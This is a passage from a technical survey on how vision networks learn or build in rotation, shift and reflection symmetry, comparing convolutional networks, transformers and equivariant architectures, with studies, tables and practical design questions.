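| Compared at equal accuracy? | yes | no |

Most of the conflict disappears when we compare the same part of the network. In the six-model study, the transformer was more rotation-equivariant after the last pooling step than any of the convolutional networks. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 were the most equivariant in their hidden layers but the least at the end. An invariant output therefore doesn't require highly equivariant hidden features. The unequal barriers found when comparing networks with their mirror images also suggest this.

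The size of the shifts probably matters less at the output, where the survey's trends also held for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

Testing the layers inside a network with whole-pixel shifts puts transformers at a disadvantage. A typical transformer cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide, so only two of the 32 shifts, 16 and 32 pixels, move the content by a whole number of patches. In a convolutional layer that has halved the resolution once, 16 of the 32 shifts move the content by a whole number of positions. For the other shifts, the expected feature map is off by a fraction of a position, and that fraction covers more of the image when the patches are large. Channel matching also can't account for a shift that mixes several channels within a token, even if the layer has lost no information.

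The low scores may therefore understate the equivariance of the transformer's layers. But the SEIS tests of February 2026 also found a vision transformer's early layers much less equivariant than a ResNet-101's, although the two networks were close by the end.

Six models are also too few for firm conclusions about architecture, especially with only one transformer and one Mixer. The same limitation applies to the correlations that Bruintjes and colleagues report between equivariance and ImageNet accuracy. For translation, the rank correlation was almost perfect at the output and weaker in the early and middle layers. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

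The comparison by Bouchacourt and colleagues is consistent with the survey. Their transformer's features were more invariant to shifts than the ResNet's before training, and its final features were still slightly more invariant after training. The untrained ResNet was equivariant to shifts rather than invariant, as one would expect from convolution. So convolution helps a network track position from the start, but it doesn't make the network's final features less sensitive to position.

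### The task

A task can require a network to ignore a transformation or to identify it. Bruintjes and colleagues compared both cases by training a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset. In the first, all digits were upright. In the other two, the digits were rotated by random multiples of 90°, and the network had to classify either the digit alone or both the digit and its rotation. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because these digits can look similar to themselves or like another digit when rotated.

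The task had little effect on rotation equivariance until the last layers. In the early and middle layers, equivariance scores were much higher than invariance scores in all three cases. Bruintjes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network learns rotated copies of features even from upright digits.

Chance matches could account for part of this gap, so interpreting it requires an untrained network as a control. The finding that the task made little difference is more reliable because all three versions had the same number of channels and the same feature map sizes.

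### Newer models

Measurements from 2026 support some of these trends, although they use different tests. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated images of letters and compared their features in four image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. In all four, the features stayed similar up to about 30° and then became less alike, most steeply in DINOv2. DINOv2 may be less invariant, or it may separate all images more strongly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the comparison didn't divide by the distance between different letters.

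They also asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. The table shows how many of the true rotated copies each model recognised among photographs and sketches rotated by multiples of 90°.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 55.3% | 14.5% |
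| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 29.2% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% |

The models almost never mistook different pictures for rotated copies. Within each Qwen family, the larger model did better, as the survey's results on scale would suggest. But the newer Qwen3-VL models did worse than the Qwen2.5-VL models of similar size. All but the smallest Qwen3-VL did much better on photographs than on sketches. The test requires a model to compare two images and answer a question, so a model could fail even if its encoder represented rotation well.

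Large-scale training doesn't guarantee a small error at the output either. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, by rotating the scene in steps of 45°. The model's average error was 7.75, compared with 0.28 for a version with added equivariant components. Neither of these 2026 studies compares error with accuracy across many image classifiers, so neither tests the survey's main correlation.

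### Images unlike the training data

A symmetry that a network learns from examples may not hold for other images. Gruver and colleagues found that LEE was higher on ImageNet's test images than on its training images. It was higher still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas, which look very different from ImageNet. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Part of it could come from lower confidence on unfamiliar images, since a less confident network's class probabilities change more when its logits change.

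Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on rotated digits, then tested them on several unfamiliar datasets. In the features before the classifier, these networks were nearly as invariant as networks with built-in equivariance, and far more invariant than untrained ones. The measure divides by the typical distance between different images in the same dataset, so a general lack of sensitivity can't explain the result. Kvinge and colleagues describe the transfer of invariance to unfamiliar datasets as mild, and recommend built-in equivariance where invariance on such data is critical.

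In 2023, Moskalev and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a network that has learned to classify rotated images uses the same evidence at every angle. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the predicted class, for an image and its rotated copy. They then turned the copy's map back to the original orientation and compared the two maps.

This test follows from the definition of invariance. If f(g·x) = f(x) for every image x, changing a pixel of the original has the same effect as changing the corresponding pixel of the rotated copy, so the saliency map must rotate with the image. If a network is invariant only on its training images, small changes to those images can have different effects at different angles.

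The experiments used small fully connected networks on digits rotated by multiples of 90° or shifted sideways. A saliency similarity of 1 means the maps match perfectly.

| Training method | Rotation: accuracy | Rotation: saliency similarity | Shift: accuracy | Shift: saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
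| Augmentation with an invariance penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The augmented networks were highly accurate but relied on different pixels at different angles. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate features for each orientation. The researchers adjusted the penalty until the networks reached the score of 0.95 in the last row, so that score is not itself a finding.

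The digits were then blended with a gradually increasing share of clothing pictures. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even when that share was small. The other two types of network kept a low error. For the penalised networks, this is partly because the penalty made them less sensitive to any change in the input.

These results may not carry over to convolutional networks or transformers. A fully connected network has to learn from data even the relation between neighbouring pixels, and these networks had only 10,000 training images. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that in networks without nonlinear activation functions, trained with squared error, augmentation and built-in constraints have the same best solutions. It also cites experiments suggesting that nonlinear networks may learn invariance if they have enough data.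 Saliency similarity would therefore be worth measuring in large vision models.

### Ensembles of augmented networks

The average output of several networks can be equivariant even when none of the individual networks is. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for infinitely many, infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights and train on every transformed copy of the data. Their average output is equivariant throughout training and for every input, including images unlike the training data.

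*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of ordinary width, random augmentation and stochastic gradient descent. The argument resembles the one for expecting a network's weights to be close to those of its mirror image. Let g·w be the weights w with every filter transformed by g. Then

f_w(g·x) = g·f_{g⁻¹·w}(x).

Running a network on a transformed image is like running a network with inversely transformed filters on the original image and then transforming the output. If the original weights w and the inversely transformed weights g⁻¹·w are equally likely after training, averaging the network's output over all possible weights gives an equivariant function.

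For example, suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an image and 0.5 for its mirror image. The same network with its filters mirrored gives 0.5 for the original image and 0.9 for the mirror image. The average of the two networks' outputs is 0.7 for both images, although neither network is invariant.

The proof requires random starting weights that don't favour any orientation and an architecture that can still represent the filters after they are transformed. Ordinary square filters meet the second condition for quarter-turns, but filters whose outline changes when turned do not. Real ensembles are also finite, so their average is only approximately equivariant.

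Gerken and Kessel trained 100 convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of orientations at which a digit received the same label as its unrotated version.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks with augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
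| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

With 8 and 16 rotations, the ensemble matched the network with built-in equivariance, whose equivariance was imperfect because of interpolation. The ensemble's symmetry isn't evidence that its members have learned the symmetry, because the theorem applies even before training.

### Which symmetries a transformer learns from few examples

In October 2026, Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied how many transformed copies of each example a transformer needs to learn a symmetry. They used a small model with two blocks, one attention head per block and no position embeddings. Its inputs were point clouds rather than images, and each token contained the coordinates of one point on a three-dimensional shape.

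The model needed the fewest copies to learn shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that change angles, such as shears, were harder still. On a standard set of 3D objects, rotations needed more copies than shifts or changes of scale.

The researchers also trained the model on small transformations and tested it on larger ones. Much of the invariance carried over, most easily for scale and least easily for shifts. PointNet, an architecture designed for point clouds, was slightly more accurate overall, but the transformer had a much smaller invariance error for shifts.

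The trained models used a different mechanism for each transformation:

- **Rotation.** Attention compares tokens through products of their coordinates. The ordinary dot product of two points doesn't change when both rotate together, so attention can stay the same at every angle.
- **Shifts.** In the first block, attention concentrated on a single landmark point, and its output tended to oppose the original coordinates. This is consistent with subtracting the landmark's position from every point. In one dimension, the points 2, 5 and 9 become 0, 3 and 7 if the first is the landmark. Shifting them all by 10 gives 12, 15 and 19, which also become 0, 3 and 7.
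- **Scale.** Layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its values, which removes most of the effect of enlarging the shape. The skip connection bypasses this step, but the attention output was large enough to outweigh what it carried.

To test the explanation for shifts, the researchers removed the skip connections from a smaller model. Without them, the model could no longer be both accurate and invariant, because it had nothing to subtract the landmark from. For rotation and scale, the evidence from full transformers is mainly activation patterns that match the proposed mechanisms.

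The rotation and shift mechanisms need tokens that contain coordinates. A vision transformer's tokens start from pixel values, and rotating the picture changes both the content of each patch and its place in the grid. The dot product of two patches generally changes too, so a vision transformer can't use these mechanisms unless earlier layers extract something like coordinates. It may therefore learn symmetries in a different order.

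## Learned symmetry compared with built-in symmetry

Engineers who need a network to respect a symmetry can let an ordinary network learn it or choose an architecture that enforces it. The two approaches are hard to compare because building in a symmetry also changes a network's size and the compute it needs.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A GCNN layer for quarter-turns with c learned filters of k × k pixels has 4c channels, since each filter has four rotated copies. Each learned filter spans all 4c input channels, so the layer has 4c²k² weights, but computing the outputs of all four copies takes 16c²k² multiplications at every position.

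| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, C channels | C²k² | C²k² |
| GCNN with equally many weights (c = C/2) | C²k² | 4C²k² |
| GCNN with equally many channels (c = C/4) | C²k²/4 | C²k² |

A GCNN with as many weights as an ordinary network therefore does four times the computation, and one that does the same computation has a quarter of the weights. Either match is valid, but a comparison should state which one it uses. Edixhoven and colleagues match the weights and mention the extra computation as a possible reason for their GCNNs' higher accuracy.

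Comparisons between published models are less informative, because the models usually differ in much more than symmetry. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* by building one architecture for 3D points and varying only the constraints on its linear layers. Enlarging the less constrained versions helped, but they still performed worse than the more constrained ones on tasks whose geometry matched the constraint.

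### Rotated digits

Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by random angles, is a common benchmark for equivariant networks. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with published results for six specialised designs, and the transformer beat four of them. It had already learned from other images by filling in hidden patches before they trained it for 100 passes through the rotated digits. Its test error was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for the early GCNN of 2016 and 0.68% for a steerable network, whose features can transform by matrices other than permutations.

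This shows that an ordinary network can compete on a task where rotation clearly matters, but not that learning the symmetry is as efficient as building it in, because the transformer was pretrained on other images. Newer equivariant designs don't necessarily have lower errors. *REViT-v2* (October 2026) reports errors of 1.7% to 1.8% for three equivariant transformers with about 100,000 parameters each. They were designed to reduce computation, which varied about twentyfold among them.

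Gruver and colleagues call test accuracy on this benchmark a strong proxy for invariance. Accuracy limits how often a network's labels can change under rotation, because two different labels for the same digit can't both be right. If e is the error rate at random angles, two rotated copies of a digit get different labels in at most 2e of cases, a bound of about 2.3% for the transformer.

High error doesn't imply low invariance, since a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly invariant. The GCNN's higher error therefore doesn't mean that it was less invariant than the transformer, because it may have made the same mistakes at every angle. The bound also applies only to predicted labels, not probabilities, and only to images like those in the test set.

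### Where built-in symmetry is inexact

Subsampling can make a GCNN's equivariance slightly inexact at some image sizes, and Edixhoven and colleagues found that training can increase the error. They trained a quarter-turn-equivariant ResNet-18 on ImageNet at the usual width of 224 pixels, which doesn't satisfy the condition for exact equivariance, and measured the error at several depths. In the last stage, the error rose sharply after the learning rate was first reduced, at epoch 30, and ended higher than with random weights. They report that a network trained on microscope images of tissue also became less equivariant, although tissue has no preferred orientation.

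The error measure isn't divided by the size of the features, so part of the rise could come from larger activations. But larger activations alone can't explain why the network's accuracy also fell, from 72.5% on upright photographs to 60.0% averaged over four orientations.

Borders are another source of error. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the choice of padding strongly affected how well their GCNNs handled new rotations, and they couldn't explain why. Interpolation adds error at angles that aren't multiples of 90°.

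An engineer can find many of these problems before training. *REViT-v2* tests three versions of its design by giving each network random weights, passing 1,024 ImageNet images and their transformed copies through it, and averaging the absolute difference between the actual and expected features.

| Built-in transformations | Error after the first layers | Error before the classifier |
|---|---|---|
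| Quarter-turns | 0.00014 | 0.0022 |
| Quarter-turns and reflections | 0.0013 | 0.00008 |
| Rotations in steps of 45° | 0.0015 | 0.00010 |

The paper attributes the errors in the last row to interpolation. Interpolation can't explain the 0.0013 error in the row above, because quarter-turns and reflections only rearrange pixels. One possible cause is subsampling, since these images were also 224 pixels wide. The network's attention windows should not cause an error, because they are 7 positions wide and the feature map is 56 positions wide after the first layers, so eight windows fit exactly.

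These errors aren't normalised, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The test should also be repeated after training, because training can enlarge an error that was negligible at the start.

### Rotations missing from the training data

The strongest argument for constraints is that they hold for images the network has never seen. Edixhoven and colleagues tested this in 2023 with standard networks, networks approximately equivariant to quarter-turns, and networks exactly equivariant to them. The two equivariant types differed only in the size of their input images. Each cell gives the accuracy on the ordinary test images, followed by the average accuracy over four orientations.

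| Dataset | Standard | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.0% / 48.1% | 72.5% / 60.0% | 72.6% / 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% / 52.7% | 94.8% / 79.2% | 93.4% / 93.4% |
| Flowers | 82.2% / 68.8% | 86.3% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 86.7% |
| Tissue images | 85.4% / 82.4% | 87.5% / 86.7% | 87.4% / 87.4% |

The averages include the upright orientation, so the standard ImageNet network was only about 41% accurate on rotated photographs. The exactly equivariant network lost no accuracy under rotation, and the standard network lost little on tissue images, whose training set already contains every orientation.

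On CIFAR-10, the approximately equivariant network beat the exactly equivariant one by 1.4 percentage points on upright images, probably because it could use the fact that they were upright. Exact equivariance also reduced accuracy on upright handwritten digits, from about 98.5% to 97.7%.

The comparison leaves out an ordinary network trained on rotated photographs, which would have lost much less accuracy. But such training covers only the rotations that the engineer includes. In another experiment, Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on digits whose angles clustered around 45°. The exactly equivariant network was almost equally accurate at all angles, while the others became much less accurate at angles that were rare in training. Its design guarantees equivariance only for quarter-turns, so some of its accuracy at 45° must come from learning.

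### Data and compute at scale

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested the common objection that constraints help mainly when data are scarce, so large networks should do without them. They used a physics problem instead of images. The networks received the shapes and positions of several colliding objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. The laws of motion don't change under rotation, reflection or translation, as long as the direction of gravity is rotated too. Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to all three transformations.

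With practically unlimited data, they varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted a curve for the best error at each budget C:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was lower by a factor of about 2. That is a large advantage, since the first formula implies that the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error. According to the curves, the factor falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap is closing.

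The saving in running time may be much smaller. Brehmer and colleagues counted the operations an efficient program would need, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant network used many small operations, which their hardware handled less efficiently.

Training on fewer examples with the same compute budget increased the equivariant network's advantage over the ordinary network. Data augmentation, which randomly transforms the examples, closed this gap if the ordinary network saw each example thousands of times. Augmentation can therefore replace a built-in constraint when data are limited and training is long. With one pass through a very large dataset, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its advantage at equal compute.

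These results cover one task and two architectures, and the largest compute budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models in 2024. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Vadgama and colleagues cite work that found no clear benefit from equivariance in particle physics, and work in which large unconstrained networks matched or beat equivariant ones in materials science.

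### Matched transformers on ImageNet

Since 2025, researchers have also made closer comparisons on photographs. Bökman and colleagues trained mirror-equivariant versions of a ResMLP, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt on 1.2 million ImageNet images, using the original models' training settings. The equivariant versions needed about half the parameters and operations and, according to Nordström, kept the originals' accuracy. The VGG11 comparison on CIFAR-10 had already shown similar accuracy with half the parameters.

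A general linear map between two pairs of mirrored features needs 2 × 2 = 4 multiplications. An equivariant map needs only two if the network changes coordinates and stores each pair as a sum and a difference. Mirroring the image changes the sign of the difference but not the sum, so an equivariant map can't mix them.

Nordström extended this to all eight rotations and reflections of a square. A general linear map between two sets of eight features needs 64 weights and 64 multiplications. In suitable coordinates, four of the eight features either stay the same or change sign under these transformations, and the other four form two pairs that transform in the same way. An equivariant map needs one weight and one multiplication for each of the first four features. Mixing the two pairs takes 2 × 2 weights, each used for both members of a pair, so it needs 8 multiplications. In total, the equivariant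 map uses 8 weights and 12 multiplications, which is 5.33 times fewer multiplications than the general map.

The largest models, which use the ViT-H design, needed about 40% fewer operations than ordinary models of the same accuracy. The reduction for the whole network is less than 5.33-fold partly because only some of the blocks use the new layers. If half the blocks used them and linear layers accounted for all of the operations, the network would need 0.5 + 0.5/5.33 = 0.59 of the original operations. Nordström found the benefit both in training on labels and in DINOv2's self-supervised training, without retuning the settings for the new design.

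Reducing the number of operations in a network doesn't always speed it up proportionally. Graphics processors must also move data in and out of memory, and for small matrix multiplications this transfer limits the speed. Nordström's analysis shows that this limit disappears as the layers become wider, so large models benefit more.

These results are the best evidence that symmetry can be built in with little loss of accuracy on photographs. *REViT-v2* also reports high ImageNet accuracy, 80.9% for its largest model compared with 72.1% for an ordinary transformer trained with rotations and flips. But that model also has 47 million parameters rather than 22 million, uses convolutions, and arranges its layers differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of symmetry.

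### When orientation carries information

Unconstrained networks are easier to build, and most software and training recipes suit them. Constraints can make training harder even when the symmetry is exact. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, uses an unconstrained architecture and learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. The strongest argument for leaving a network unconstrained is that a dataset may be less symmetric than the task.

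*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of asymmetry. A task is asymmetric if rotating an input should change the answer in a way that the assumed action doesn't describe. A dataset is asymmetric if some orientations are more common than others, even when the correct answer never changes, which the paper calls distributional symmetry breaking. For example, most photographs of mugs show them upright, although the label "mug" is correct at any angle.

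They measure it by training a small classifier to recognise rotated data:

1. Split the dataset in half.
2. Transform every example in one half by a randomly chosen member of the group.
3. Train the classifier to tell the halves apart, and measure its accuracy on new examples prepared in the same way.

If every orientation is equally common, the classifier can only guess and will be 50% accurate. If every image is upright and the group consists of quarter-turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. A quarter of the images in the transformed half receive a rotation of 0°, so an eighth of all images are indistinguishable from untouched ones but have the other label. More generally, for an image whose four orientations have probabilities θ₁ to θ₄, the best accuracy is

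1 − ½ Σ min(¼, θᵢ).

If 70% of copies are upright and 10% are in each of the other three orientations, this is 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.3) = 72.5%. Lawrence and colleagues measured 86.9% for ordinary MNIST digits and 93.9% for ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object models, under arbitrary 3D rotations.

They then compared ordinary networks, with and without rotated training data, with networks that had built-in invariance.

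| Network | Digits, original | Digits, rotated | 3D objects, original | 3D objects, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rotations in training | 98.8% | 40.7% | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, rotations in training | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Built-in invariance | 98.0% | same | 60.1% | same |

On the original, aligned 3D objects, networks that ignored orientation scored 16 to 18 percentage points lower than those that used it. On rotated objects, networks that used orientation performed very poorly. Which network is better therefore depends on whether the objects will still be aligned when the network is in use.

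Two sets of molecules were also strongly aligned, but rotation-equivariant networks and augmentation usually helped or did little harm, even on the original test data. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that a molecule's orientation carries little information about its properties. To test this, they predicted labels from orientation alone, with and without random rotation. For the 3D objects, the original orientations gave 1.41 times the accuracy of the randomly rotated ones. For the molecular properties they tested, the advantage was only about 2% to 5%.

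Scale may also matter. The classifier recognised rotation in 98.3% of whole molecules from one dataset but in only 65.9% of small fragments. For the 3D objects, its accuracy rose from 55.6% for neighbourhoods of 10 points to 96.6% for whole objects. If photographs behave similarly, small patches with edges and textures would be nearly symmetric, while whole scenes would not. A network could then benefit from equivariant early layers and unconstrained late layers. Nordström's hybrid models are built this way, and the largest one matched the accuracy of an ordinary transformer.

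Lawrence and colleagues also proved that augmentation can hurt even when the correct answer is invariant. They studied linear regression with both invariant and non-invariant features. When the number of examples n is well above the number of features d and there is no penalty on the weights, augmentation always reduces the expected error, from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1), where d₀ is the number of invariant features and σ² is the noise variance. For n = 100, d = 50 and d₀ = 10, the error falls from 1.02σ² to 0.11σ². With more features than examples, augmentation can increase the error. A feature that changes under rotation helps predict the answer if it is strongly correlated with an invariant feature, and augmentation makes the rotation-dependent feature useless.

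### Constraints that relax layer by layer

Instead of choosing between a constrained and an unconstrained layer, a designer can add the two:

output = f_eq(z) + γ f_free(z).

The layer is equivariant when γ = 0, and a larger γ allows a greater departure. Choosing γ for every layer is difficult, so Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, learn it during training. Each layer starts with γ = 1, and the training objective includes a term λγ. λ grows as long as γ is positive, which increases the pressure on γ toward zero. If the free part doesn't improve predictions, γ approaches zero. If it does, γ keeps oscillating or settles only under constant pressure, which suggests that the data don't fully obey the symmetry. In that case, a relaxed version of the method gives each layer an allowance for γ and balances the size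 of that allowance against accuracy.

On recordings of a person running, this version reduced the prediction error from 35.3 to 23.8. The early layers received larger allowances than the late ones, the opposite of what we might expect for photographs. This is a good reason to learn the allowances rather than set them by hand. The method also helped with simulated particles whose motion is fully symmetric. A network that became equivariant by the end of training did slightly better with 5,000 examples than a strictly constrained one did with 9,000, so temporarily relaxing the constraint can make training easier.

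A small γ doesn't guarantee a small equivariance error. Manolache and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a network with L layers. In the simplest case, where no component or group action amplifies its input, the bound is 2γL(1 + γ)^(L−1) times the length of the input. With γ = 0.01 and ten layers, the bound is 22% of the input's length. The actual error may be much smaller, so it is worth measuring.

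In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) connect γ directly to the symmetry of the data. For each pair of a layer's input and the correct answer, their method computes a learned score and subtracts the average score for transformed versions of the pair. If the transformed pairs are as common as the originals, these differences average to zero, and the free part disappears. They prove that the free part's final weight can't exceed a constant times the distance between the data's distribution and a fully symmetric version of it.

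On 3D objects from ModelNet40, the method raised accuracy over that of a strictly equivariant network from 68% to 80% for randomly rotated objects and from 68% to 90% for aligned ones. The network for rotated objects became equivariant again and kept 2 million active parameters, while the one for aligned objects kept 4.5 million. Much of the gain on aligned objects probably comes from using their orientation, in which case it would disappear if the objects were turned. Neither study tested photographs.

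### Approximate symmetry by averaging

Any network can be made invariant by averaging its outputs over all transformed copies of the input. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, asked how many copies this requires. They consider weighted averages

Σ ω(g) f(g⁻¹·x),

where the weights ω(g) add up to 1 and don't depend on the image. For a sufficiently varied class of functions, exact symmetry requires every one of the group's |G| transformations. Approximate symmetry, in which the average squared change under a transformation falls to a fraction ε of its original value, requires at most about (8/3) ln|G| / ε.

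Random sampling explains the difference. For any one function, averaging over n randomly chosen transformations leaves about 1/n of the squared asymmetry. The logarithm appears because the same set of transformations must work for every function in the class. Exact symmetry requires removing all the asymmetry from every function, and only an equally weighted average over all transformations does that.

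The saving matters only for large groups. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 55 copies for the eight rotations and reflections of a square, but eight are enough for exact symmetry. For the orderings of 20 objects, it gives about 1,130 copies instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The theorem also applies only to averaging over finite groups. A GCNN gets exact symmetry by sharing weights, while an unconstrained network learns symmetry through training, so the theorem doesn't show which is easier.

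### Questions to ask when choosing

- **Which transformations will the network meet in use?** If they include some that are rare or absent in the training data, a constraint is safer than relying on learning. If the images will always be upright, a rotation constraint may discard useful information.
- **Does orientation help to predict the answer?** The classifier test shows whether the data are aligned, and predicting labels from orientation alone shows whether this matters. Repeating the classifier test on small patches can suggest which layers to constrain.
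- **How large an error is acceptable?** If the application needs an exact guarantee, check the stride and image size, then test the design with random weights and again after training. If a small error is acceptable, augmentation or a relaxed constraint may be enough.
- **Are there few examples but plenty of training time?** Augmentation may then match a constraint. With abundant data and a fixed amount of compute, it's worth training small versions of both networks to see which improves faster.
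- **Which cost matters most?** Weight sharing may save memory without saving computation, and fewer operations may not save time. The only reliable way to compare speed is to run both networks on the intended hardware.
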